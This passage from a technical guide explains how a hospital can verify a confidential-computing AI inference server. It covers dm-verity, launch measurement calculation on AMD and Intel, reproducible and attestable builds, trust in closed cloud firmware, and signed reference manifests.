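Wilke and Scopelliti solve this with *dm-verity*, a part of the Linux kernel that checks a disk against a single hash. Their tool divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes together until one is left, the root hash. In a simplified version with four blocks, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄,

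root hash = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

When the kernel reads the third block, it recalculates h₃, combines it with the stored h₄ and the stored hash of the first pair, and compares the result with the root hash. If they differ, the kernel halts. The kernel checks blocks as it reads them, so it doesn't need to hash the whole disk before starting.

The root hash isn't secret, but the host must not be able to change it undetected, so the tool puts it in the kernel's command line. The launch measurement covers the command line's hash, the command line contains the root hash, and the root hash covers every block on the disk. If an attacker changes one byte on the disk, reading that block fails unless they also replace the root hash, which changes the measurement.

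A disk protected by dm-verity is read-only. Writable folders, such as those for temporary files and logs, go into the VM's encrypted memory, which slows startup and uses memory that an inference server may need. The disk also can't hold secrets, because dm-verity doesn't encrypt it. If the disk must be confidential, Wilke and Scopelliti encrypt it and add an integrity check. The VM then has to wait during boot until the owner has verified its evidence and sent the key.

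Containers need one more step, because a server usually downloads them after it starts. The company can write each container's digest, the hash that identifies its exact contents, into a configuration file on the protected disk, and the server can refuse any container whose digest isn't listed. A name such as "inference-server:latest" isn't enough, since whoever runs the download site can attach that name to different software. On TDX, a program on the protected disk can instead extend RTMR3 with each container's digest before starting it. The hospital then reads the digests in the event log, and the company can change a container without changing the disk image.

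### One image in four sizes

Suppose the company offers its image on machines with 4, 8, 16 and 32 virtual processors. On AMD with kernel hashing, the number of launch measurements the hospital has to accept is

sizes × processor models × firmware builds × image builds

With one model, one firmware build and one image, the number of expected values is 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the cloud also uses a second processor model with a different signature, the number rises to 8. It rises to 16 while the company is replacing an old image with a new one, and to 32 if the cloud changes its firmware during the same period. Calculating all these values takes little computing. The tool adds the processors last and one at a time, so the value for four processors is an intermediate result in the calculation for eight.

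If the launch measurement covers only the firmware, the hospital needs four values no matter how often the company changes its image, because these values don't depend on the code that handles patient records. This makes the list easier to maintain.

On TDX with direct boot, the hospital needs seven values: one for MRTD, four for RTMR0, and one each for RTMR1 and RTMR2. RTMR0 varies because it covers the memory layout and the tables that describe the devices. A new image with a new kernel and initial file system adds only two values, whereas on AMD it doubles the list.

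If the hospital checks each register separately and accepts any listed value, it also accepts the old kernel with the new initial file system, a combination that the company may never have tested or that may bring back an old flaw. The hospital should therefore list the RTMR1 and RTMR2 values in pairs.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the measurement the hospital calculates for the eight-processor AMD machine differs from the one in the report, the hospital has to guess which input was wrong, change it, and calculate again. It can try a different processor count or model, 0x1 instead of 0x21 for the guest features, last month's firmware, or no kernel hashing.

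If one of these changes produces the reported value, the hospital knows what the machine started with, but the machine may still be unacceptable. For example, a match without kernel hashing means the host could have loaded any kernel, so the hospital should continue to refuse the machine.

If two inputs are wrong, the hash will still differ after the hospital corrects one of them. A script can instead try every combination. Four VM sizes, three processor models, two feature values and two firmware builds make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 calculations. Alternatively, the hospital can simplify a test machine, say to one processor and no kernel hashing, until its measurement matches the calculated value, and then restore one setting at a time.

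The tool's options don't cover every cause of a mismatch. According to the notes to apuslabs' *snp-guard*, certain versions of QEMU and the Linux kernel change the processors' starting state, which alters the measurement even when every file is right. The tool can write the expected state to a file for comparison. The command line is another common cause of mismatches. On a running machine, it often shows an extra entry at the front that names the kernel file, and Aleksander tells readers to leave this entry out when they build the image.

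Mismatches on TDX are easier to locate. A wrong MRTD points to the firmware, and a wrong RTMR0 often points to the machine's size or settings. The hospital can narrow down the cause further by comparing the event log, entry by entry, with that of a good machine. Programs such as *TDX Measurement Tool* read and replay the log inside the guest, which is useful for debugging. But the hospital's own verifier should do the replay when deciding whether to trust the VM, since a compromised guest can display any result.

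A correct file may seem to be missing from the log. In *Calculate measurements outside of TDX* (YurkoWasHere, 2024), a discussion on the website of Ubuntu's TDX project, a user hashed the firmware, kernel, command line and initial file system but found only the initial file system's hash in the log. The firmware's hash shouldn't be there, because MRTD covers the firmware. For the other two, a developer of a similar tool suggested that TDX had measured the data as it was in memory, not on disk. The machine's memory size may also matter, since virtee's tool assumes more than 2.75 GB when it calculates RTMR1 and RTMR2 on their own.

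The device tables, which the host supplies, are the hardest part of RTMR0 to predict. virtee's tool can generate them for direct boot on Ubuntu 25.04. In other cases the operator has to extract them from a running VM with the same settings, so the expected value depends on data from the host that the hospital is trying to check. The tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel will run, so someone should read the tables before the hospital approves the value. The tool can produce a readable version.

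## Showing that a measured binary came from published source code

All of these calculations start from finished files. If the company sends the hospital a kernel and an initial file system, the hospital can predict the launch measurement and check it against the server's report. A match shows that the server started with those files, but not which source code they came from. The company could publish harmless source code, compile a version that also copies patient records to its own storage, and send the hospital that version. The prediction would still match. Poll and Meyer warned in the slides for their talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, that any trusted software vendor can do this.

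The company may not know that its binary is malicious. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which makes network management software. The attackers took over the build server and swapped a source file during compilation. The source repository never changed, so reviewers could not find the malicious code there, and customers installed the compromised software as an ordinary update.

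If a build is reproducible, meaning its output is always identical, an outsider can read the source code, build it on their own computer, and calculate the launch measurement from the result. If that measurement matches the one in the server's report, the server is running the code the outsider read. The hospital doesn't have to do this itself. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people could rebuild each release and publish the measurements for everyone else.

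### Why two builds of the same source differ

Most software doesn't build identically by default, so someone whose rebuild gives the wrong hash can't tell whether the cause is a timestamp or a backdoor.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | C's `__DATE__` macro writes the date into the program | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which many tools use instead of the clock, to a fixed time |
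| Folder path | C's `__FILE__` macro can write the full path of the source file | Build in a fixed folder, or replace the path with GCC's `-ffile-prefix-map` |
| File order | Two disks list the same folder in different orders | Sort the list before processing it |
| Archive metadata | An archive records each file's owner and modification time | Write constant values |
| Builder's identity | The Linux kernel records the user and computer that built it | Set both to constants |
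| Unpinned dependencies | The build downloads whichever library version is newest | Pin every input by hash, including the compiler |
| Leftover files | The image contains installation logs and download caches | Delete them before finishing the image |
| Certificates and secrets | A web server creates its own certificate during the build | Create or deliver them after the machine has passed attestation |
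| Signing keys | The kernel build makes a new key each time to sign its modules | Turn this off, or supply a published signature as an input |

Comparing smaller pieces helps to find the cause of a mismatch. Lilly (2026), in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, did this for Meta by building the kernel twice, hashing every object file (the compiled form of one source file) after each build, and comparing the two lists. Each mismatch pointed to a particular cause, which Lilly fixed before building again. Once all of the roughly 4,800 object files matched, the complete kernels matched too. Lilly used the public version of Linux and hasn't yet repeated the work on Meta's production kernel, which has further patches.

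One of Lilly's fixes was to turn off module signing, which normally lets the kernel check add-on code before loading it. Losing this check matters less in a confidential VM with a dm-verity disk, since the launch measurement covers any modules stored there.

### Nix, Bazel, Yocto, mkosi and Docker

Build tools differ mainly in how strictly they control what goes into a build.

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness for this purpose |
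|---|---|---|
| Nix | Builds each package in a sandbox from inputs pinned by hash | A compiler or script can still give varying output |
| Bazel | Runs each build step in a sandbox and tracks the hashes of its inputs | Developers have to pin the tools and outside dependencies as well |
| Yocto | Compiles a whole operating system from source | Slow builds and complicated configuration |
| mkosi | Assembles an image from a Linux distribution's ready-made packages | The verifier has to trust those packages or rebuild them separately |
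| Docker | Follows a recipe, the Dockerfile, that often downloads current packages | The same recipe usually gives a different image |

Nix has the most evidence behind it. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of its package collection taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built. Depending on the snapshot, 69% to 91% were identical to the originals, and the rate tended to rise over time. Embedded dates caused about 15% of the mismatches.

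Even 91% isn't enough for a whole system, because a single package that builds differently changes the image's hash. If an image had 50 packages and each had an independent 91% chance of matching, all 50 would match only 0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, and core packages do better than average, but a team still has to choose its packages carefully or fix the ones that don't match.

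Flashbots, which builds TDX images for the Ethereum blockchain, has used both Yocto and mkosi. Flashbots' *Beyond Yocto* says Yocto produces small images that are identical no matter which machine builds them. But building one from source took hours and hundreds of gigabytes of disk space, and the team sometimes had to adapt security fixes itself. With mkosi, the team could get Debian's fixes by changing one line that names a dated snapshot of Debian's packages. A developer commenting on the post reported a faster Yocto build, about 45 minutes for an image that supports confidential GPUs.

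With mkosi, repeating the build shows only that someone assembled the image correctly from Debian's packages. Debian compiled those packages on its own servers, so a sceptical verifier has to check the packages too. Flashbots found that Debian's public rebuilding service had reproduced every package the Flashbots image needed. According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), its software now blocks new packages from the next release if they can't be reproduced, as well as updates that make an existing package unreproducible.

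Docker builds are much less reproducible. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built images twice from each of 1,123 working Dockerfiles, and only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 pairs (18.6%) identical, but the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed. One of Solarin's examples is llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models. Its Dockerfile upgrades the system to whatever versions are current and leaves download caches in the image. The hospital should expect similar problems with an inference server.

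Solarin's two builds ran close together on the same system. Reproducing a build gets harder with time. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds from 2023 less than two years later. About 72% still produced an image, but none had its original hash. The researchers could compare 1,116 images with the originals file by file, and only four matched in every file. Following the usual advice, such as pinning versions, was only weakly associated with better results.

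The hospital can still pin the digest of a finished Docker image, but reproducing that digest from the recipe is difficult. Developers who need containers can build the image with Nix and still run it with Docker. On Nitro, they should also check AWS's own tools, because Imamura warns that the standard build process for enclave images generally isn't reproducible.

### Rebuilding 115 confidential computing applications

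Wilde and colleagues started with 232 entries from a public list of SGX projects and 35 products from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept active projects whose code runs in a protected environment or becomes part of software that does. Marketplace products also had to be available without first contacting the vendor. This left 95 applications from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, with one in both. They could reproduce only ten of these 115 applications.

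Of the 88 applications that outsiders couldn't test, 59 had public source code but no measurement or binary to compare a build with, seven had a measurement or binary but no source code, and 22 had neither. Many of the 59 might be reproducible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

The researchers first tried to reproduce the remaining 27 using only the public instructions. They compiled 25 and got the expected measurement for seven. They then contacted the developers of the other 20, learned the cause of the problem in nine cases, and reproduced three more. In total, they reproduced ten, or 37% of the applications they could test.

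None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible, so Wilde and colleagues compared rates among the other 84. Two of those didn't specify their hardware.

| Group | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Built with a ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Built with a Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| No build system specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |
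| Intel SGX | 65 | 6 | 9.2% |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Intel TDX | 3 | 0 | 0% |

If the build system made no difference, rates at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time (p = 0.012). Teams that care about reproducibility are more likely to choose Nix, so this doesn't prove that switching to Nix would help. The researchers found no significant relationship for hardware type (p = 0.099), but with three TDX projects and 14 SEV-SNP projects, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

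The researchers needed help to reproduce three projects, in each case because documentation was missing. One was CCF, Microsoft's framework for shared databases and ledgers. Version 5.0.6 for SGX compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement until Microsoft supplied the folder path its build server had used. Microsoft documents the build properly for the newer SEV-SNP version, which the researchers reproduced without help. Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX, took more work. Its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04, but the official release was built on Debian 11 with particular dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables.

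Secret Network, a blockchain with private contracts, had a different result on each of three platforms. Its SGX build includes a signature made with the developers' private key, so nobody else can produce the same enclave. The researchers reproduced the SEV-SNP version. On TDX, the launch register and one of the four runtime registers matched the release, but the other three didn't, and the developers never explained why.

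A verifier shouldn't count two matches out of five as partial success. Two of the runtime registers usually cover the kernel, command line and initial file system, and since only one runtime register matched, at least one of those two must have been wrong. Matching firmware doesn't show what code would handle a patient's records.

### Why developers rarely make builds reproducible

The researchers also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects. Only one called reproducibility a priority and held back releases that failed the test, while eight gave it little or no priority. Seven associated reproducibility with repeating published results or a program's output, and only three described it as getting the same binary from the same source.

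Half of the interviewees mentioned limited control over the build environment. In a large organisation, a separate team may run the build servers, so a developer who finds the cause of a mismatch may not be allowed to fix it. But the cost can be moderate. One project assigned a full-time employee to the problem for five or six weeks, and the maintainer who prioritised it estimated the long-run cost at 5% to 10% of the development budget. The same maintainer said many customers are happy with "a checkbox" and that customers lose interest when they learn what verification involves.

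Another interviewee considered reproducibility practically impossible for whole confidential VMs because they contain much more software than an SGX enclave. The four successful SEV-SNP rebuilds are evidence against this. Half of the interview participants held academic positions, so their views may not be typical of commercial developers.

A stronger objection is that publishing a security fix can help attackers. The company has to publish the new source code before anyone can check the new binary, and attackers can use that code to find the vulnerability and exploit servers that haven't been updated. The hospital may therefore have to choose between accepting an urgent update before anyone has rebuilt it from the source and continuing to send records to a server with a known flaw.

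### What a matching rebuild can miss

If the build tools are compromised, rebuilding a program with them reproduces the malicious code. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes malicious code hidden in strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from programs after compilation. The source code and compiler are both clean, but every rebuild that uses the same copy of strip produces the same malicious binary. Rebuilding with independently obtained tools would help. An established test for compilers is to rebuild the compiler with a second, unrelated one and compare the results.

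The auditor should also rebuild from the exact repository version that reviewers have read, because a release archive can contain different files. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, the attacker put a malicious file in the release archive but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt from the archive would have included that file.

Somebody also has to do the rebuilding. Debian has a service for this, but Nix routinely monitors only the packages in two of its installation images, according to Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann's 2025 study. *Lila* (2026) presents a decentralised system for monitoring Nix packages more widely. No such service will automatically check the company's inference server. If the company publishes everything required but nobody repeats the build, the hospital has no more evidence than before, although the company runs a greater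 risk of getting caught.

### Attestable builds

An attestable build gives the hospital evidence about a build that nobody repeats. The company builds its software inside a confidential machine, and the hardware signs a record linking the source code to the output. In Hugenroth and colleagues' design, a build has five steps:

1. A fresh confidential machine starts from a public image with a known measurement. The image contains the build tools and a small recording program.
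2. The recording program starts a sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash. The recording program accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's own code runs.
4. The sandbox runs the build and reports the hash of the output.
5. The hardware signs the image's measurement, the source hash and the output hash together. The machine is then destroyed.

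The sandbox is necessary because the confidential machine keeps the host out but doesn't control what happens inside. Without the sandbox, a hostile build script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless project. A false output hash is less of a problem, since it won't match the file that the customer receives.

To use the record, the hospital checks the hardware's signature, compares the image's measurement with a reference value, and confirms that the source hash belongs to the version its auditor read. If the output is a VM image, the hospital also checks the image's hash and calculates the launch measurement from it. These checks take moments, and the project doesn't have to be reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on AWS Nitro with 11 projects, including five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, and didn't have to change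 any source code.

Starting the machine took 42 seconds on average. Building all 11 projects one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, an increase of 14%. A stricter sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% more than on the ordinary server. Clang, a large compiler, took 54 minutes on the ordinary server, 63 minutes in the enclave and 79 minutes with the stricter sandbox. Some small projects built faster inside the enclave, probably because it kept all the files in memory.

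The hospital still has to trust the hardware maker, the recording program, the sandbox and the compiler inside the image. With the Nitro prototype, it also has to trust AWS. The image needs its own reference value too, so the same problem arises for the image. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend making the first build image reproducible, starting from as little existing code as possible.

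*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) does this for a similar system on AMD and Intel confidential VMs. Anyone can rebuild its image from public source, confirm the launch measurement and add it to an allow-list. However, Kettle doesn't yet have the inner sandbox, so a malicious build script has a better chance of interfering with the record. It also doesn't protect against invasive physical attacks by whoever houses the machine.

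The two methods also work together. If its build is reproducible, the company can run it on confidential machines from AMD, Intel and Arm and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, an attacker would have had to compromise all three makers' hardware to falsify the result, so the hospital needs only one of them to be sound and doesn't have to know which. This doesn't protect against a malicious tool that all three builds share.

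For its own server, the hospital should ask for a reproducible base system and pay an independent party to rebuild it. An attestable build would suit the inference containers, which change every few weeks and are hard to reproduce. The independent party would then have to rebuild the builder's image only when it changes, instead of rebuilding every new container. This could work even if the company won't publish its source code, a case that *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses. The hospital already trusts AMD, so building on AMD hardware wouldn't require trust in another chipmaker, but a single flaw in that hardware could undermine both the build record and the running server.

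## Accepting cloud firmware that the tenant cannot rebuild

The company can publish the source code for its own server, but the cloud provider usually supplies the guest firmware and may keep its source private. Without that source, the hospital can't rebuild the firmware or connect its measurement to any code it could read. The provider may also install a new version whenever the VM restarts. *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, 2024) describes reliance on such firmware as "blind trust" in the provider.

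The firmware runs inside the VM before the kernel, so a malicious version could start a different kernel. On TDX, the firmware also makes the first entries in the runtime registers. It could therefore record the hash of an approved kernel and load another. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) concludes that anyone who relies on these registers on Google Cloud is trusting Google's firmware.

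### Google's launch endorsements

For each firmware build, Google signs a launch endorsement, a file that lists the launch measurements the build should produce. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes how to use it. On an AMD machine, the hospital's verifier would:

1. Take the 48-byte measurement from the attestation report.
2. Download the endorsement from a public storage bucket, where the file's name is the measurement itself.
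3. Check that Google's root key signed the certificate of a second key, and that the second key signed the endorsement.
4. Compare the reported measurement with the one listed for a VM with that number of virtual processors.
5. Read the firmware's digest from the endorsement, download the firmware file stored under that digest, hash the file and compare the two.

The procedure for TDX is the same, with MRTD as the measurement. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives a single command that does the first four steps and prints nothing if they succeed.

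The fifth step shows only that the downloaded file is the one the endorsement names. To confirm that this file produces the reported measurement, the hospital has to calculate the launch measurement from it. Google publishes the 2 MiB file so that outsiders can do this, and its open-source gce-tcb-verifier project contains the code for the calculation.

deeglaze, in *gce-tcb-verifier*, describes how Google looks after the keys. deeglaze, the project's primary author, wanted to sign each release offline in a secure room, but this plan was too slow to win approval. Google instead keeps the root key in a hardware security module and signs with ordinary software keys, which it replaces for almost every release. The hospital should therefore pin the root certificate, because a policy that pinned a signing key would soon stop working.

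### What a policy can require

| Field in the endorsement | Contents | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SVN | Google's security version number for the firmware, given separately for SEV-SNP and TDX | Require a minimum |
| Measurements | On AMD, one for each number of virtual processors; on TDX, one for each memory configuration | Accept only the VM sizes the company rents |
| Digest | Hash of the firmware file | Accept only builds on the hospital's own list |
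| Image ID (AMD only) | A random identifier for each build | Accept or exclude one release |
| Launch policy (AMD only) | The permission bits to expect with this firmware | Require the report to match |
| Timestamp and changelist number | A date, and the internal source version behind the build | Record them for later investigation |

The digest is the easiest field to pin, because it is the same for every size of machine.

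A policy should also set a minimum SVN. The verifier looks up whatever measurement the machine reports, so without a further rule it will accept any build with an endorsement in the bucket, including an old one with a known flaw. Google's one-command example doesn't check for a minimum. The SVN comes from Google's signed statement, not the processor, so it is only as reliable as Google's numbering.

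### The objection to closed firmware

If all these checks succeed, the hospital knows that Google issued the firmware and that the VM started with it, but not whether the firmware is harmless.

In *Open source OVMF binaries*, a thread on Google's public forum, a user asked whether Google published the firmware's source in a form that others could reproduce. Someone who evidently worked on the firmware answered, "Not currently," and explained that reproducibility is hard to maintain because any update to the compiler or to the open-source project behind the firmware can break it. The developer hoped to offer signed build provenance instead. The user replied that customers must then still trust Google's binary, although confidential computing is supposed to move that trust to the hardware maker.

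The developer didn't dispute this, but said that Google had planned for a single firmware build, which could not suit every customer's risk tolerance, and that customers who wanted more should tell their sales representatives. For now, the developer said, the signatures showed that customers were getting releases that had passed Google's internal checks, "not one-offs that could be construed as a targeted attack".

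In another thread, *How do I validate an attestation's measurement against a bare metal machine?*, fwoodruff tried to rule out a firmware backdoor by running the same disk image on Google Cloud and on a separate TDX machine. The launch register and three runtime registers all differed, as they would with different firmware. Someone replied that attestation added little value unless Google opened the source.

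The signature still protects the hospital against a rogue administrator or an intruder who controls one host but not Google's signing keys, because the verifier would detect substituted firmware. The hospital can also save each firmware file and have an expert examine it later, though deeglaze warns in *Transparency has value* that reading machine code is slow and error-prone.

The signature does not protect customers against Google itself, or against a government that can compel it to cooperate, because Google could sign a special build for one customer and every check would succeed. Customers therefore rely on Google's internal rules to prevent one-off builds, unless they can compare the builds they receive, for example through a transparency log. deeglaze argues that cloud providers must either publish their firmware's source or let customers supply their own firmware, and considers publication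 the higher priority.

### What outsiders can rebuild on AWS and Azure

AWS publishes the source of the guest firmware for its AMD machines. Anyone with Nix can build the firmware file with one command, then compute the launch measurement from it using virtee's measurement tool, set to EC2. The hospital doesn't need AWS's signature to do this. Eisoldt and colleagues compared the three largest clouds and found that outsiders could reproduce the firmware measurement only for AWS.

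However, AWS's launch measurement stops at the firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers couldn't replace the firmware with a version that measures more. They also found that an AWS tool modified disk images before launch and didn't let customers export the modified images. AWS has since added a way to build reproducible machine images, described in *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS*. It relies on a virtual security chip (TPM) that AWS's hypervisor manages, so the hospital would have to trust AWS for everything after the firmware.

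Azure's confidential containers run inside a "utility VM", which contains an operating system and a program that starts the containers. The tenant writes a policy listing the permitted containers, and the AMD attestation report includes the policy's hash. The utility VM enforces the policy, but Microsoft supplies that VM, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that it was closed source.

Microsoft signs an endorsement that contains the utility VM's expected launch measurement, and Azure places it in a folder that the container can read. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, part of the CCF documentation, explains that a CCF network can store the identity of an endorsement's issuer and then admit only machines with an endorsement from the same issuer. The network's operators can also approve particular measurements.

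If the hospital uses Microsoft's attestation service as its verifier, it receives a signed token containing the results. The sample token in Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* has one guest SVN of 2, among the values from AMD's report, and another of 100, in the endorsement. A policy that requires at least 100 but checks the value from AMD's report would refuse every machine like the one in the sample. The token also labels the utility VM "azure-compliant-uvm". If the hospital checks only this label, Microsoft decides which builds are acceptable.

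Azure's ordinary confidential VMs have a further layer, the paravisor. Oo's *OpenHCL* defines it as firmware that runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level. It provides devices and a virtual TPM, so Windows and older versions of Linux can run without all the changes a confidential VM would otherwise need. According to Microsoft, the hardware's report covers the paravisor and includes the virtual TPM's public key. The TPM then reports on the operating system.

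The hospital can't easily bypass this layer. Suzaki (2026) tested several clouds in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* and found that Azure delivered its evidence through the virtual TPM. On Azure's TDX machines, all four runtime registers contained only zeros, and no event log was available. Google Cloud, by contrast, gave direct access to the hardware's evidence.

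Microsoft has released an open-source paravisor called OpenHCL, and Quarkslab's *The IGVM file format* notes that anyone can build it from source. Windows Report's *Introducing OpenHCL* covered the October 2024 announcement, in which Microsoft said Azure was already using it, but Eisoldt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Azure's confidential VMs were not yet using it. The documentation of Constellation, software for running clusters of confidential VMs, still lists Azure's firmware as impossible to review. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a build that reproduces the measurement in Azure's reports, and without one the hospital can't get a reference value from the public source.

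| Service | Source of the measured firmware | Can outsiders reproduce the measurement from source? | What else the provider offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, SEV-SNP | Public | Yes | Released firmware files |
| Google Cloud, SEV-SNP and TDX | Closed | No, only from the finished firmware file | Signed endorsements and the firmware file |
| Azure confidential containers | Closed | No | Signed endorsements for the utility VM |
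| Azure confidential VMs | Public for OpenHCL, without a confirmed link to the production build | No | A signature that appears in the hardware's report |

The signature in the last row is in AMD's identity block, so a policy can accept firmware by checking the digest of Azure's signing key, as Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes.

### Firmware supplied by the tenant

If the company could bring its own firmware, the hospital could have an independent party rebuild it like any other part of the image. *Introducing F-UKI, Guest Firmware in a UKI for Confidential Cloud Deployments* (Sinha, 2025) presents a design that adds firmware to a unified kernel image.

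The VM starts with the cloud's firmware, which loads the company's image from disk. The image then gives the hypervisor the memory address of the company's firmware and requests a reset. The hypervisor copies the new firmware into the VM's protected memory and restarts the VM. The company's firmware checks the kernel and initial file system against hashes built into it. The hospital doesn't have to trust the cloud's firmware from the first start, because the new launch measurement will not match the expected value if that firmware substituted something else.

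Sinha argues that cloud providers would benefit too, because they would no longer be responsible for complicated software inside a customer's VM or have to explain a changed measurement while a vulnerability is still secret. But in February 2025 the design was only a prototype for QEMU. Eisoldt and colleagues found no large cloud that accepted customers' firmware.

Some of the groundwork for firmware that tenants can rebuild now exists. *edk2 goes igvm* (2026) reports that OVMF has initial support for IGVM, a file format that specifies which parts of memory the hypervisor should include in the launch measurement. VPSBG, a smaller hosting provider, publishes instructions for rebuilding the firmware it uses for measured boot, although they don't apply to its standard SEV-SNP servers. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies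 treat open-source firmware as a prerequisite for independent verification.

### When the cloud updates without notice

Google Cloud upgrades the firmware when a VM resets, and deeglaze writes that customers can't opt out. Customers who run their own verifiers therefore often see measurements they don't recognize. But central control can speed up security fixes. In 2023, after the discovery of BlackLotus, a threat to the firmware's boot protections, providers could move VMs to corrected firmware faster than most customers could have themselves.

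A policy may also miss the change completely. Google keeps the firmware's value in its virtual TPM constant across upgrades, so that new firmware doesn't block workloads. If the hospital checks only that value, it can't distinguish new firmware from old. The launch measurement does change, and the hospital can respond in four ways:

| Policy | After an unannounced update | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
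| Accept anything the provider signed | Service continues | Old, flawed builds also pass |
| Accept only pinned builds | Each VM fails the check after its next reset, until the hospital approves the new build | Outages |
| Accept signed builds with a minimum SVN | Service continues if the new SVN is high enough | The provider decides what counts as a security fix |
| Refuse firmware that nobody outside can rebuild | The update has no effect, because the hospital doesn't use the service | Fewer clouds to choose from |

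Pinning is less useful for closed firmware than for the company's containers. When the new build arrives, the hospital's staff can't read what changed, and the company can't return to the previous version. Delaying acceptance of the new build mainly gives other people time to report problems.

A minimum SVN avoids most outages. It can't reject a flawed release while accepting an older release without the flaw, but the hospital can exclude the flawed release by its digest.

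On Google Cloud, the hospital should require a valid endorsement and a minimum SVN. Its verifier should save the firmware file and alert staff whenever a new digest appears. When Google raises the SVN, the company can reset its VMs to get the new firmware, and the hospital can then raise its minimum. On AWS, an independent party can rebuild each new release and read the changes before the hospital approves it, but the service may be unavailable until then.

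If the hospital requires that the cloud provider be unable to read patient records, Google's and Microsoft's signatures can't meet that requirement. AWS's firmware can, but the hospital would still need hardware evidence for the kernel and everything after it. At present, the hospital would probably need a smaller provider with rebuildable firmware and kernel hashing, or servers it runs itself.

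## Using signed manifests from chip and GPU makers

A cloud provider's launch endorsement covers only the guest firmware. For the GPU and other devices in the server, the hospital needs expected values from the manufacturers. A manufacturer can publish these in a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed file that lists the expected measurements of one firmware or driver version. The hospital's verifier can download the right file and compare its values with the device's measurements, without anyone copying hashes by hand.

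### The structure of a CoRIM file

If every manufacturer invents its own format, every verifier needs separate code for each one. The IETF's draft standard for a common format is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, or CoRIM. It uses CBOR, a compact binary encoding similar in purpose to JSON. As Birkholz and colleagues define it, a signed file has three nested parts:

- The *envelope* holds the signature and the signer's identity, and it can also hold the dates between which the signature is valid. The signature covers the identity and dates as well as the contents.
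- Inside the envelope are one or more *modules*. Each describes some hardware or firmware and has its own identifier and version number.
- Each module contains *triples*, statements that link an environment to a set of values. An environment can be a whole class of devices, such as one model of network card, or a single device.

A reference triple lists the measurements that the device should report. An endorsed triple adds facts that the device doesn't report about itself, and a conditional version adds them only if the device is in a particular state.

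In the draft's example, a fictitious manufacturer's manifest lists two acceptable digests for one firmware component. A certification company signs a separate manifest, which adds a certificate number if the component has the first digest. When a device reports that digest, the verifier records that the manufacturer, Acme, has confirmed the measurement and that the certifier has vouched for the build. A device with the other digest would match Acme's manifest but get no certificate number. Under a policy requiring certification, the hospital would refuse that device even though Acme lists its firmware as acceptable.

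### A match with three fields

Suppose the company's server has a network card whose manufacturer publishes a reference triple for that model. The triple contains an exact digest for the card's permanent boot code, a minimum SVN for its updatable firmware, and one byte of settings. Only the last three bits of that byte matter for security, and the last bit turns on debugging. The manufacturer therefore supplies a mask with a 1 for every bit the verifier should compare.

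| Element | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Digest 7c41… | Digest 7c41… | Match, because the digests are equal |
| Firmware | SVN of at least 6 | SVN 7 | Match, because 7 ≥ 6 |
| Settings | 00000100, mask 00000111 | 10110100 | Match, because both end in 100 |

For the settings, the verifier checks that

reported AND mask = expected AND mask

where AND keeps a bit only if it is 1 in both numbers. Both sides come to 00000100. If someone turned on debugging, the card would report 10110101, the left side would be 00000101, and the match would fail. All three elements have to match, so SVN 5 would also be enough to make the triple fail.

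The verifier ignores anything the card reports that the triple leaves out, so if the manufacturer forgot to include the settings, a card with debugging on would match. It is safer when the card leaves something out, because a triple that lists a field can't match a card that doesn't report it. When both sides give digests from several hash functions, the digests must agree for every function they share. Otherwise, an attacker could pass by matching only the digest from the weakest function.

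When a match fails, the verifier following the draft's procedure keeps the reported values but doesn't mark them as confirmed by the manufacturer. This doesn't automatically lead to refusal, so the hospital's policy has to require that confirmation.

### The draft's status and its profiles

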